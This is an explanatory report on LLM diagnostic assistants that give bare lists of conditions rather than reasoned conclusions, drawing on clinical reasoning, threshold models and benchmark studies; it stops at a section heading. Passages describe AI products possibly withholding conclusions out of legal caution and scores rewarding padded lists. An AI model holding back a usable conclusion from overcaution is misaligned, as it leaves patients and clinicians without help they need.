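# LLM diagnostic assistants that list conditions without a reasoned conclusion: clinical risks and human oversight

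## Differential diagnosis and LLM assistants

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. A clinician weighs these conditions and revises the set as evidence arrives. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such a set in seconds from a typed description of symptoms, and doctors and patients now use them for this. But the reply often just lists diseases, perhaps with a line about each, without indicating which is most likely, why, what danger remains or what to do next.

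A fragmented differential lists possible conditions without explaining how they relate to the findings, to each other or to a next step. A reasoned conclusion includes a leading diagnosis, or a plain statement that the evidence does not allow one. It also includes the evidence for and against, the dangers not yet ruled out and the next step. Learning to turn a list into such a conclusion is a large part of doctors' training.

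### From symptoms to treatment

In an invented case, a 48-year-old patient has chest pain and breathlessness that began suddenly this morning, two days after a long flight. The pain is sharp, on the right side, and worse with a deep breath. The patient has no fever, cough or leg swelling and has never had a blood clot.

A clinician who hears this story first condenses it into a short summary of the features that matter most. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026), a guide for hospital doctors, calls this summary a problem representation. Here it might be "middle-aged adult with sudden pain on breathing in, breathlessness and recent long immobility." Writing it already involves some of the reasoning, because the clinician has to decide that the flight belongs in the summary.

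The next step is to use the summary to list possible diagnoses. A pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs (usually from a leg vein), fits the whole history fairly well. A muscle strained while hauling a suitcase would explain the pain but hardly the breathlessness. Pneumonia usually causes fever or a cough. A heart attack, a collapsed lung and a panic attack are also possible.

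Next, the clinician examines the patient and chooses tests that can distinguish between the possible conditions. The clinician checks for a heart attack with an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A chest X-ray can show pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A D-dimer blood test is useful mainly for ruling out a clot in the lung. If the patient's risk did not already look high, a normal result makes a clot very unlikely. A raised result proves little, since infection, surgery and old age also raise D-dimer. If the clinician strongly suspects a clot from the start, they skip this test and order a CT scan of the lung arteries.

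The clinician then chooses a working diagnosis, the explanation to act on for now. They can treat a disease before they are certain of it if its probability is above the treatment threshold, the point beyond which treating does more good than harm on average. This threshold is lower when the disease is deadly and the treatment fairly safe. For example, doctors who strongly suspect a pulmonary embolism often give an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, before a scan confirms the diagnosis.

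Doctors may also need to return to the differential after treatment begins. Barish and colleagues build their guide around a 70-year-old woman with metastatic stomach cancer and heart failure, whose doctors attributed her low oxygen to pneumonia and worsening heart failure and treated both. On the third hospital day she needed more oxygen than before, and this new finding reopened the differential. If her doctors had carried on without reconsidering, they would have committed premature closure, settling on one diagnosis before adequately testing the alternatives.

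Clinicians decide what stays on the list by how dangerous a condition is as well as how likely it is. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, fits the invented patient poorly and is rare. But it can kill within hours, and the anticoagulant that treats a lung clot can worsen the bleeding from a torn aorta. A clinician therefore keeps it on the list until the examination and tests have made it unlikely enough to drop. Doctors call such conditions "can't-miss" diagnoses. In effect, they rank conditions both by probability and by the harm of missing them, but a single ranked list can show only one of these orderings.

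### What an LLM assistant adds

An LLM learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of what came before. An LLM assistant is a product that combines such a model with a chat window, standing instructions, and often a search tool or access to records. Whether a reply about symptoms ends in a conclusion depends on the model's training and on the request.

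Many current models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The user may see all of this text, a summary or none of it. Barish and colleagues recommend these "reasoning" models over faster ones for complicated differentials, partly because they believe the step-by-step processing mirrors human clinical reasoning. The resemblance may be superficial, since a displayed step can look like a doctor's thought without having affected the answer. Researchers call the degree to which the displayed steps determined the answer faithfulness.

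Suppose the invented patient's description goes to an assistant. One possible reply is this:

> Chest pain and breathlessness after a flight can have several causes:
>
> - Muscle strain
> - Pneumonia
> - Pulmonary embolism
> - Heart attack
> - Panic attack

The reply ends there. Every item on it is defensible, and the order has no stated meaning. Here is another possible reply to the same description:

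> The leading diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It would explain the sudden start, the pain on breathing in and the breathlessness, and a recent long flight raises the risk. You have no leg swelling and no earlier clot, which counts slightly against it, but many people with a clot in the lung have neither. A strained muscle could cause the pain but would not explain the breathlessness. Pneumonia is less likely without fever or cough. Your description does not rule out a heart attack, a collapsed lung or a tear in the aorta, all of which can be emergencies. You should go to an emergency department now, and you should not drive yourself. You can expect a heart tracing, an oxygen reading, blood tests and a chest X-ray. The doctors will estimate how likely a clot is and choose between a D-dimer blood test and an immediate CT scan. If they exclude a clot, the other explanations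 become more likely.

A reply for a clinician would have the same parts in different wording. The second reply could still be wrong, and it gives no probabilities. But a reader can check it, because it ties each claim to a finding and describes what would overturn it.

Top-k accuracy, a common measure of diagnostic software, would give the two replies much closer scores than they deserve. It is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k items of a list, so if the patient does have a clot, both replies count as correct at k = 5. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) used this measure on a medical version of Google's PaLM 2, a model long since superseded. On 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's ten-item list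 in 59 percent of cases and at the top in 29 percent. In roughly half of the cases where the list included the correct diagnosis, a reader who trusted the first item would therefore have picked the wrong disease.

The same study shows that a model sometimes gives a bare list because the user asked for one. The researchers' prompt requested the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line, with as many distinct possibilities as the model could cover. Their sample output starts with Sézary syndrome, a rare lymphoma of the skin and blood, and ends with lupus, without explaining any of the diagnoses. When the team gave the model to doctors, the suggested opening question also asked "why", and the replies averaged about 240 words.

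Barish and colleagues recommend that doctors ask an LLM for more than a list of conditions. Their sample prompt requests a ranked differential with supporting and refuting features for each diagnosis, plus any can't-miss conditions. This covers most of a reasoned conclusion except the next step, which they expect the physician to supply. They also want physicians to think the case through before consulting an LLM, and not to use one in time-critical emergencies such as cardiac arrest. In their example of a woman with cancer, the LLM's output included lung damage from paclitaxel, her chemotherapy drug, a possibility nobody had considered. Her doctor consulted lung specialists and started prednisone, and she went home on day seven. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

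### Earlier diagnostic programs

Diagnostic software produced lists of possible diseases long before LLMs. According to *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* (2023), INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine, and its successor Quick Medical Reference (QMR) ranked diseases using two hand-built scores. "Evoking strength" measured how strongly a finding suggests a disease, from 0 for a nonspecific finding to 5 for one that always suggests the disease. "Frequency" measured how often patients with the disease have the finding. Breathlessness, for example, would have a low evoking strength for pulmonary embolism, since dozens of diseases cause it, but a high frequency. QMR could also sort a patient's findings into clusters and assign a different disease to each. Another program, Iliad, started from the prevalence of each disease and adjusted it for the findings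 using Bayes' rule.

Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain, which has been in use since 1986 and ranks its suggestions with what *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records* (2018) calls a pseudoprobability algorithm. Isabel, a later web-based system, now grades its suggestions. In the rare-disease cases of *Cracking the code* (2025), Isabel returned more than ten suggestions every time. Among the first ten, a median of four were labelled "more likely" and five "likely", so the labels usually did not single out one diagnosis.

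These programs often listed the correct diagnosis but ranked it first much less often. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (2016), a systematic review, includes two studies that reported how often the correct diagnosis came first, which was in 28 and 23 percent of cases. Figures for the top ten ranged from 44 to 78 percent. The case sets differ too much for a fair comparison with PaLM 2, but it seems to show a similar gap between listing the correct diagnosis and ranking it first. Experts who judged the output of four programs found only 21 to 46 percent of the suggested diagnoses appropriate.

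These limitations were tolerable because a physician was supposed to finish the reasoning. The design of *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006) reflects that assumption. In the study, 76 students and doctors worked through 751 case episodes, recording their own diagnoses and plans, then revising them after consulting Isabel. The list worked as a reminder. In 94 episodes (12.5 percent), the user added at least one clinically important diagnosis, and nobody deleted a clinically significant one. The effect on plans was more mixed. Users added important tests in some episodes, but in 44 they removed important tests they had already planned. Seeing more possible diagnoses did not reliably lead to a better next step, even for people with medical training.

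### Who uses LLM assistants in late 2026

Physicians have taken up AI quickly, though diagnosis is a minor use. The American Medical Association's release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 percent of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. According to the association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), 39 percent use AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17 percent use it for assistive diagnosis.

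Records of actual queries show a similar pattern. A study in *JAMA* examined how about 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* (2026) adds that diagnosis made up 13.9 percent of physicians' queries, and treatment and management 33.1 percent. Given the number of users, even 13.9 percent is a large number of diagnostic questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data, and the study did not measure how the answers affected patients.

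OpenAI offers separate versions of ChatGPT for clinicians and for the public. The help page for *ChatGPT for Clinicians* restricts the service to US clinicians who can prove their license. It says that answers come with citations, lists "Reasoning through differentials" among the common uses, and leaves responsibility for every care decision with the clinician. In January, OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, with a sample screen that shows a differential as a table with likelihoods and sources. In November, the company announced agents that operate healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, 2026).

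Far more people use the public version. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's own count in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and since July US adults have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to it. Both versions run on models of the GPT-5 family. They differ most in the reader's position. A clinician can examine the patient, order the troponin test and notice that an item is missing from the list, while a patient usually has only the text. But clinicians too can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

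OpenAI says the consumer product is for understanding and preparation. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced the health feature in January, describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But a quarter of the 3,488 US adults Pew Research Center surveyed in June 2026 for *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) said they use AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher in Boston, accepts that people will ask chatbots about their symptoms. In Harvard Health's *AI in health care*, he advises patients to have the chatbot interview them as a doctor would, instead of typing in a list of symptoms, and to treat the result only as a first step before talking to a professional. When ChatGPT's health feature reached Android phones in November, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) noted that OpenAI recommends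 immediate professional help for urgent symptoms. That advice helps patients who already know their symptoms are urgent, but someone with a sore chest and a list that runs from muscle strain to heart attack may not know.

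## What a list without a conclusion leaves out

The bare list in the invented case (muscle strain, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart attack, panic attack) is a fragmented differential because it lacks the links that would let someone act on it. A reply can have only some of the five links, so fragmentation is a matter of degree.

A list without a conclusion leaves out how the findings relate to each candidate condition. A patient who knows that pneumonia is less likely without fever, and later remembers a feverish night, can move pneumonia up the list. If the list gives only names, the patient has no way to use that memory to reorder it.

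The list also leaves out how likely each condition is relative to the others, though a reader may take the order of the items as a ranking. Phrases such as "quite unlikely" help only a little, since one person may take that to mean 5 percent and another 20 percent.

The list also leaves out severity. A panic attack and a heart attack appear on adjacent lines, although a day's delay can kill a patient with a heart attack and will rarely harm one with a panic attack.

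A clinician's differential also reflects what has been examined and tested so far. Some conditions remain on it because a test failed to exclude them, others because nobody has tested for them yet, and some have dropped off because the examination made them very unlikely. A bare list omits these reasons. Aortic dissection is absent from the five items, and the patient cannot know whether the model had grounds for leaving it out or never generated it.

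Finally, a list without a conclusion leaves out what to do next, how soon to do it, and which result would change the plan. An assistant may end its list with advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, but that is too general to serve as a next step, because the assistant could say the same about a bruised rib or a torn aorta.

Some experiments on "lists" use lists that contain more than the names of conditions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with radiologists for which GPT-4 ranked five diagnoses and briefly justified each, so the lists had at least two of the links.

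### Premature closure, factual errors and honest uncertainty

Premature closure is nearly the opposite fault. If an assistant told the invented patient, "You strained a muscle lifting your suitcase; take ibuprofen and rest," it would be giving a conclusion, and even a reason, without testing the alternatives. The suitcase is a convincing but not decisive feature, and *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care before patients reach hospital, notes that premature closure can start from such features.

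Premature closure can be corrected by considering more alternatives, but a fragmented list needs more reasoning about the alternatives already on it. A developer who trains a model to offer more possibilities, hoping to prevent premature closure, may only get longer lists. A bare list can even lead its reader to premature closure. A hopeful patient given five conditions with no indication of how likely each is may settle on muscle strain, and a frightened one on a heart attack.

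A factual error is a false statement about medicine or the patient, such as the claim that a normal oxygen reading excludes a clot. A reviewer can find such errors by checking each sentence separately. The five-item list would pass that review because its fault is that it omits the reasoning that would relate the items to each other. A reasoned conclusion may well rest on a false claim, but a reader can see that claim and challenge it.

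An assistant can be honestly uncertain and still give a reasoned conclusion. It might reply: "This description does not separate a clot from pneumonia. Both need an examination today, and a chest X-ray and a D-dimer test would help to tell them apart." This reply doesn't choose a diagnosis, but it explains what is uncertain and gives a plan that fits the uncertainty. "It could be many things" does neither. One way to tell an honest statement of uncertainty from a stock disclaimer is to check whether it would have to change for a patient with a different history.

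### When to treat and when to test

Whether to act on a diagnosis depends on quantities that a list of names does not contain. The classic account comes from Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. In the simplest case, a patient has some disease with probability p, one treatment exists and no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, meaning how much better off that patient is with the treatment than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease. Treating does more good than harm on average when

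p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If a treatment would help the sick as much as it would harm the healthy, the threshold is 50 percent. If it would help them 99 times as much, the threshold is 1 percent, so a doctor should treat even some patients who almost certainly don't have the disease.

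The doctor can usually also test first, and for this option Pauker and Kassirer define two further thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the test is not worth doing, so the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the disease is so likely that the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

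### Two patients with the same list

Suppose two people type in chest pain and breathlessness after a flight, and both receive the same five-item list. One is the invented 48-year-old, who has sudden pain after a long flight. The other is a 25-year-old who took a one-hour flight and lifted a heavy bag into the overhead locker. The 25-year-old can reproduce the pain by pressing on one spot and feels breathless mainly because deep breaths hurt.

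The following numbers are illustrative and not medical guidance. Suppose the probability of a pulmonary embolism is 20 percent in the 48-year-old and 3 percent in the 25-year-old. A clot can be the leading diagnosis at 20 percent because many other explanations share the remaining 80 percent, and each can be less likely than a clot. For an anticoagulant, let H = 1 and B = 9, both measured in the same unit of risk of death. The treatment threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If no test were available, a doctor should treat the 48-year-old, who probably has no clot, but not the 25-year-old.

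A D-dimer test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50 is positive in 95 percent of patients with a clot and negative in 50 percent of patients without one. Of 1,000 patients like the 48-year-old, 200 have a clot, and 190 of them test positive and 10 negative. Of the 800 without a clot, 400 test positive and 400 negative. So 190 of the 590 patients who test positive have a clot, about 32 percent, as do 10 of the 410 who test negative, about 2.4 percent. The same calculation with a starting probability of 3 percent gives the other column of the table.

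| | 25-year-old | 48-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clot before the test | 3% | 20% |
| After a negative test | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| After a positive test | 5.6% | 32% |
| Decision at a 10% threshold | No treatment, whatever the result | Treat if positive, not if negative |

The test result determines whether to treat the 48-year-old, but it cannot do so for the 25-year-old, whose probability of disease stays below 10 percent even after a positive result. If the test has no cost or risk, the testing threshold is about 5.5 percent and the test-treatment threshold is about 53 percent, and only the 48-year-old's probability before testing falls between them.

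The harm from managing the two patients the same way can also be calculated. Testing 1,000 patients like the 48-year-old and treating those who test positive gives 190 × 9 − 400 × 1 = 1,310 units of net benefit, compared with 1,000 units for treating everyone without a test. For 1,000 patients like the 25-year-old, the same policy does about 230 units of net harm, because nearly all the positive results are false.

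In a real hospital, a raised D-dimer usually leads to a CT scan, and with that second step available, some doctors would reasonably test the 25-year-old as well. They would still need a rough estimate of the probability to make that choice, and the list doesn't include one.

Even a correctly ranked list doesn't show how likely each condition is. A list that ranks muscle strain first, pneumonia second and a clot third would look the same whether their probabilities were 80, 10 and 3 percent or 35, 25 and 20 percent.

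Whether to treat one condition can also depend on how likely another is. The value H = 1 assumes that a patient without a clot has nothing that an anticoagulant makes much worse. Suppose that 2 percent of patients without a clot have an aortic dissection, and that the drug does 50 units of harm to each patient who has one. The average harm to patients without a clot then nearly doubles, to 1.98, and the treatment threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. The 48-year-old's 20 percent probability of a clot is now only just above it. So before a scan, a doctor needs some estimate of the probability of dissection to decide whether to treat for a clot.

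### How far the threshold model can be trusted

The threshold depends on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against the consequences of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to it. If a patient weighs the harms twice as heavily as the example assumes, the threshold is 20 percent instead of 10, and the options become about equally good for the 48-year-old. A reply that gives the probability and the main risk lets patients apply these preferences to the decision.

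Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. When a doctor is deciding whether to continue anticoagulants after a first clot, another clot is both the recurrent disease and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. If the calculation counts it as both, the classic formula no longer applies. For such cases, they take the diagnosis as certain and calculate how high the risk of the bad outcome must be before treatment is worthwhile. The example of the two patients avoids the problem by measuring benefit and harm in deaths, not clots.

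Doctors follow the model only roughly. *How do physicians decide to treat* gave 41 practising physicians written cases of pulmonary embolism and acute myeloid leukaemia and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. More of them treated as the ratio rose, as the model predicts. But a version of the model in which doctors try to avoid the choice they would most regret fitted their decisions marginally better than the version based on expected benefit. The review of prehospital care describes a related tendency, omission bias, in which people judge harm from their own action as worse than the same harm from inaction. In one case, involving a 15-year-old, the clinicians reflected that they had judged the risk of bleeding from an anticoagulant as worse than the risk of letting a clot spread to the lungs.

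These findings show that the model does not fully describe how doctors make decisions. The point about lists still holds, because a doctor who decides based on regret still needs to know how likely the disease is and what happens if it goes untreated.

### The illusion of completeness

A list also affects how people judge what is not on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this using diagrams that sort the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches. In a later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), they describe showing one group of college students a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures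 belonged to each branch they could see.

Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "other" and 39 percent to the starting system, ignition and mischief together. When those three branches were removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed, with the battery's share rising from 26 to 43 percent. When the other three named branches were removed instead, "other" should have risen to 61.1 percent, but it reached only 22.7 percent.

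Experience with cars did little to prevent this error. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who had worked for about 15 years on average. Mechanics who saw the first of the shortened trees assigned 21.5 percent to "other", compared with the 44.1 percent implied by their colleagues' answers to the full tree. These groups were small (16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 the full one), but the shortfall is large. The result is more striking because the researchers had told the students in the instructions that the categories probably did not cover every possibility, and had given them a line for the rest, which the five-item list in the invented case lacks.

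In the same experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they split its branch in two. Similarly, a diagnostic assistant may make a harmless cause of chest pain seem more likely if it lists "muscle strain", "bruised rib" and "inflamed rib cartilage" separately instead of listing "chest wall pain" once.

Doctors show the same pattern in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about the same patient, a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent.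 Those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 percent. The average for gastroenteritis was 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

Naming more conditions also changed decisions. The same researchers gave 148 medical students the case of a 43-year-old woman with fever, headache and tender sinuses who took steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. Every student read that "many diagnoses are possible given this limited information". Half of them saw only sinusitis named in that sentence, and 20 percent of this group recommended a CT scan of the head. The other half saw four more conditions named, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain, and 32 percent recommended the scan. A general warning about other possibilities therefore did not have the same effect as naming them. The study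 does not establish which group was closer to right.

Redelmeier and colleagues favour an explanation based on support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and they give a more detailed description a higher probability. Naming a possibility reminds people of it or makes it more vivid. The effect also makes people overestimate the probability of whichever possibility they are considering. When 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same heart attack patient, the average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164 percent. Someone who considers the items on a list one at a time may likewise overestimate the probability of each.

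None of these experiments involved an LLM, so applying them to chatbot replies is an inference. The same inference gives some support to long lists, because a ten-item reply omits less than the two or three diagnoses that come to a doctor's mind unaided. But readers cannot tell from a longer list how much remains unlisted, so some researchers have built systems that return a set of diagnoses with a stated rate at which such sets contain the right one.

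### The objection that a list is only a memory aid

Defenders of plain lists can argue that this expects too much of them, because a list of possible conditions is a reminder, like a pilot's checklist, and the doctor supplies the reasoning. They can add that leaving out a conclusion may even be safer, since a system that has not examined the patient could lead a tired doctor towards a confident wrong answer.

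Good evidence supports this view. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes three earlier studies in which family doctors received diagnostic suggestions before they had begun to test their own ideas. Two used written cases and the third used actors playing patients. In all three, the suggestions made the doctors more accurate without significantly lengthening consultations or increasing the number of tests. The Isabel trial of 2006, in which the list reminded some users of important diagnoses, also supports it.

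Kourtidis and colleagues then tried to find out why early suggestions help. In their first experiment, 194 family doctors in England each worked through a case of chest pain and one of breathlessness. They read a short description, gave an initial diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In one of the two cases, they had to look at a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses for at least ten seconds before they received further, somewhat ambiguous findings. The list had little measurable effect. Doctors changed their initial diagnosis in 50 percent of cases with the list and 47 percent without it. Their certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they ordered practically the same number of tests.

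Two further experiments also showed no clear, consistent effect on the doctors' reasoning. Throughout the experiments, doctors who were sure of their first diagnosis searched less, judged new information with more bias and changed their minds less often. The researchers suggest that a list could make this worse, since a doctor who sees a favoured diagnosis on it may take that as confirmation. In the first experiment, the doctors had committed to a diagnosis in writing before they saw the list, which may have weakened its effect. The earlier gains in accuracy still stand, but nobody has shown that they came from doctors reasoning better about the items on the list.

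The objection also assumes that doctors can supply the missing probabilities. *Medicine in words and numbers* notes that the threshold approach is valid only if the physician's estimate is reasonably accurate and unbiased, and that people in general are poor at estimating probabilities. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul read short case descriptions and estimated the probability of disease. Before any test result, their median estimate was 10 percent for breast cancer, compared with an evidence-based 0.2 percent, and 5 percent for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.06 percent. Errors this large could put a doctor's estimate on the wrong side of almost any threshold.

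A better-informed estimate in the reply might help such a doctor if it is sound, but a false "3 percent" does more harm than a bare list. So even for tasks that need a conclusion, the objection supports leaving out numbers that the model cannot justify, but not the reasons, the dangers and the next step, which need no precise probability.

The memory-aid defence holds best for a trained clinician who has the patient at hand, has not yet settled on a diagnosis, and asks only what else could explain the findings. Barish and colleagues' patient with stomach cancer is a good example, because her doctors had not thought of paclitaxel as a possible cause. The defence also holds for a student who is practising how to weigh a differential and would learn less if the assistant did it. For these uses, alphabetical order, which Kourtidis and colleagues used, is less misleading than an order that only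 looks like a ranking.

The defence that a list serves as a reminder fails when the reply is the last thing someone reads before acting. This can happen to a patient deciding at home whether to go to an emergency department, or to a clinician who is working outside their specialty or has no time to finish the reasoning. The defence also fails when a clinician asks what to do next, because a reminder does not answer that question. An assistant that cannot identify the type of user can still put the urgent step and the reasons for it above the list, which adds a few seconds of reading for an expert.

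## Why models give lists without conclusions, and how often their differentials fall short

An assistant may return a bare list because the prompt asked for one, as with PaLM 2, and researchers still write such prompts. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models gather clinical evidence, includes a prompt that requires the model to reply only in JSON, a rigid data format. The reply must list one to five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The format has no field for reasons, dangers or a next step, so a model that follows the instructions cannot give a reasoned conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requests up to ten ranked diagnoses, followed by the tests that would rule some of them out.

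In *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, researchers asked ten LLMs for a single next action, a few fixed fields and a rationale of at most 50 words. They judged that 56.4 percent of the replies fully agreed with the reference answer. When they also marked replies down for missing detail, the figure fell to 45.5 percent. Most of the replies that lost marks had left out details the prompt had not required, such as how long to treat or when to reassess. When only contradictions counted against a reply, agreement rose to 56.2 percent.

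The prompt is therefore the best demonstrated of the possible causes, at least for replies in a fixed format. It explains less when a patient only types in symptoms and gets a list back. The cause must then be the product's standing instructions, which outsiders often cannot see, or the model's training.

### Scores that reward inclusion

Scores such as top-k accuracy give credit for including the correct diagnosis, and a longer list is more likely to include it. Brodeur and colleagues used such a score in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a 2026 paper in *Science* on OpenAI's o1 models. According to epocrates, the model's differential included the correct diagnosis in 78.3 percent of 143 difficult published cases and ranked it first in 52 percent. When the list included the correct diagnosis, it therefore came first only about two-thirds of the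 time, though this was an improvement on about half for PaLM 2.

The Substack writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that several of the paper's scores favour long answers. The prompt set no limit on the length of the differential, and the correct diagnosis earned full credit anywhere in it. For one patient, who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. Graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. On a question about unexplained weight loss, each of 22 checklist items earned points and unnecessary tests carried no penalty, so a doctor who ordered only the four tests that matter would score poorly.

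Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) penalise long lists in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They deduct a point for each suggested diagnosis beyond ten, or beyond twice the number in the experts' reference list if that is larger. If the experts name five, a model can suggest ten without penalty and only its five best matches count, so suggesting ten is still safer than suggesting five.

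These studies show that a model can score well without giving a conclusion, so developers who rely on such scores have little reason to notice when one is missing. The scores could also lead models to write longer lists if developers trained models on them or used them to choose between versions of a model. This is an inference, because none of the studies shows a developer doing either.

### Cautious training and cautious products

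AI companies also say that they direct people with medical questions to professionals, according to statements to the *Financial Times* relayed in *Chatboții AI pun diagnostice greșite în peste 80% dintre cazurile medicale* (Ion, 2026). Anthropic said it trains Claude to do this, and Google said it designed Gemini to do the same. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits medical advice that requires a licence unless a professional is appropriately involved, and the company says ChatGPT's health feature is not intended for diagnosis.

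This could produce lists because five possible conditions look like general information, while "you probably have a clot in the lung" looks like a doctor's opinion, with the legal duties that may follow. A company that wants to avoid giving diagnoses might train a model, or write its standing instructions, so that it stops at the list. This too is an inference. Showing it would require comparing the same model with and without the cautious training or instructions, and the companies' statements include no such comparison. A model can also send someone to a professional without leaving out the conclusion. The fuller of the two replies to the invented patient with chest pain names a leading diagnosis and sends the patient to an emergency department.

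However, *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (ICT&health) reports that some tuning meant to make models "more helpful" has increased their overconfidence. The finding comes from the script concordance research described below, in which models tended to commit themselves too strongly. A model may well add "see a doctor" to every reply and still be overconfident about the diagnosis.

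### Facts the model never asks for

A differential often can't be narrowed because one fact is missing. The 25-year-old and the 48-year-old with chest pain may receive the same list if neither mentions whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain. A doctor would ask or press on the chest, but a model that immediately answers the first message does neither.

Braitsch and colleagues measured how often models leave facts uncollected. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 invented but realistic cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning long-term treatment. At each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, alternatives and a treatment plan. The 32 models averaged 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the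 first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. The researchers point out that a model that settles on one type of acute leukaemia without considering the others will not request the tests that would distinguish between them.

Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't establish that asking more would have made a model more accurate, since stronger models may be better at both questioning and diagnosis. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a newer test of 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, two models covered similar shares of the questions that the researchers considered essential but differed widely in accuracy. DeepSeek-v4-pro covered 87.8 percent of these questions and reached the correct diagnosis in 29.4 percent of tasks, while Kimi-K2.6 covered 84.7 percent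 and was right in 77.2 percent.

These tests show that models often commit to an answer before they have the facts. It is reasonable to infer that missing facts also lead to lists without conclusions, but neither test measured this. When a fact is missing, a model's output could still identify it, which would give the reader a next step.

### Answers cut off or stored in the wrong place

Some conclusions may be missing for technical reasons. Developers usually limit the number of tokens, or word fragments, in a reply, and on many systems the chain of thought counts toward that limit. If a model writes its list first and then reaches the limit, the reader gets only the list. Software can also store the reasoning and the answer in separate fields and display only one of them.

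*From Hindsight to Foresight* documents two replies that ended up in the wrong place. In one part of the study, which had a 7,500-token limit, the researchers recovered them from the field that the provider reserves for reasoning. A program that read only the answer field would have missed them. Two replies in one experiment don't show how often this happens in products that patients and doctors use. Misplaced replies seem unlikely to explain most bare lists, because many of those lists end neatly, with an offer of further help.

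### Rao and colleagues' test of 21 models

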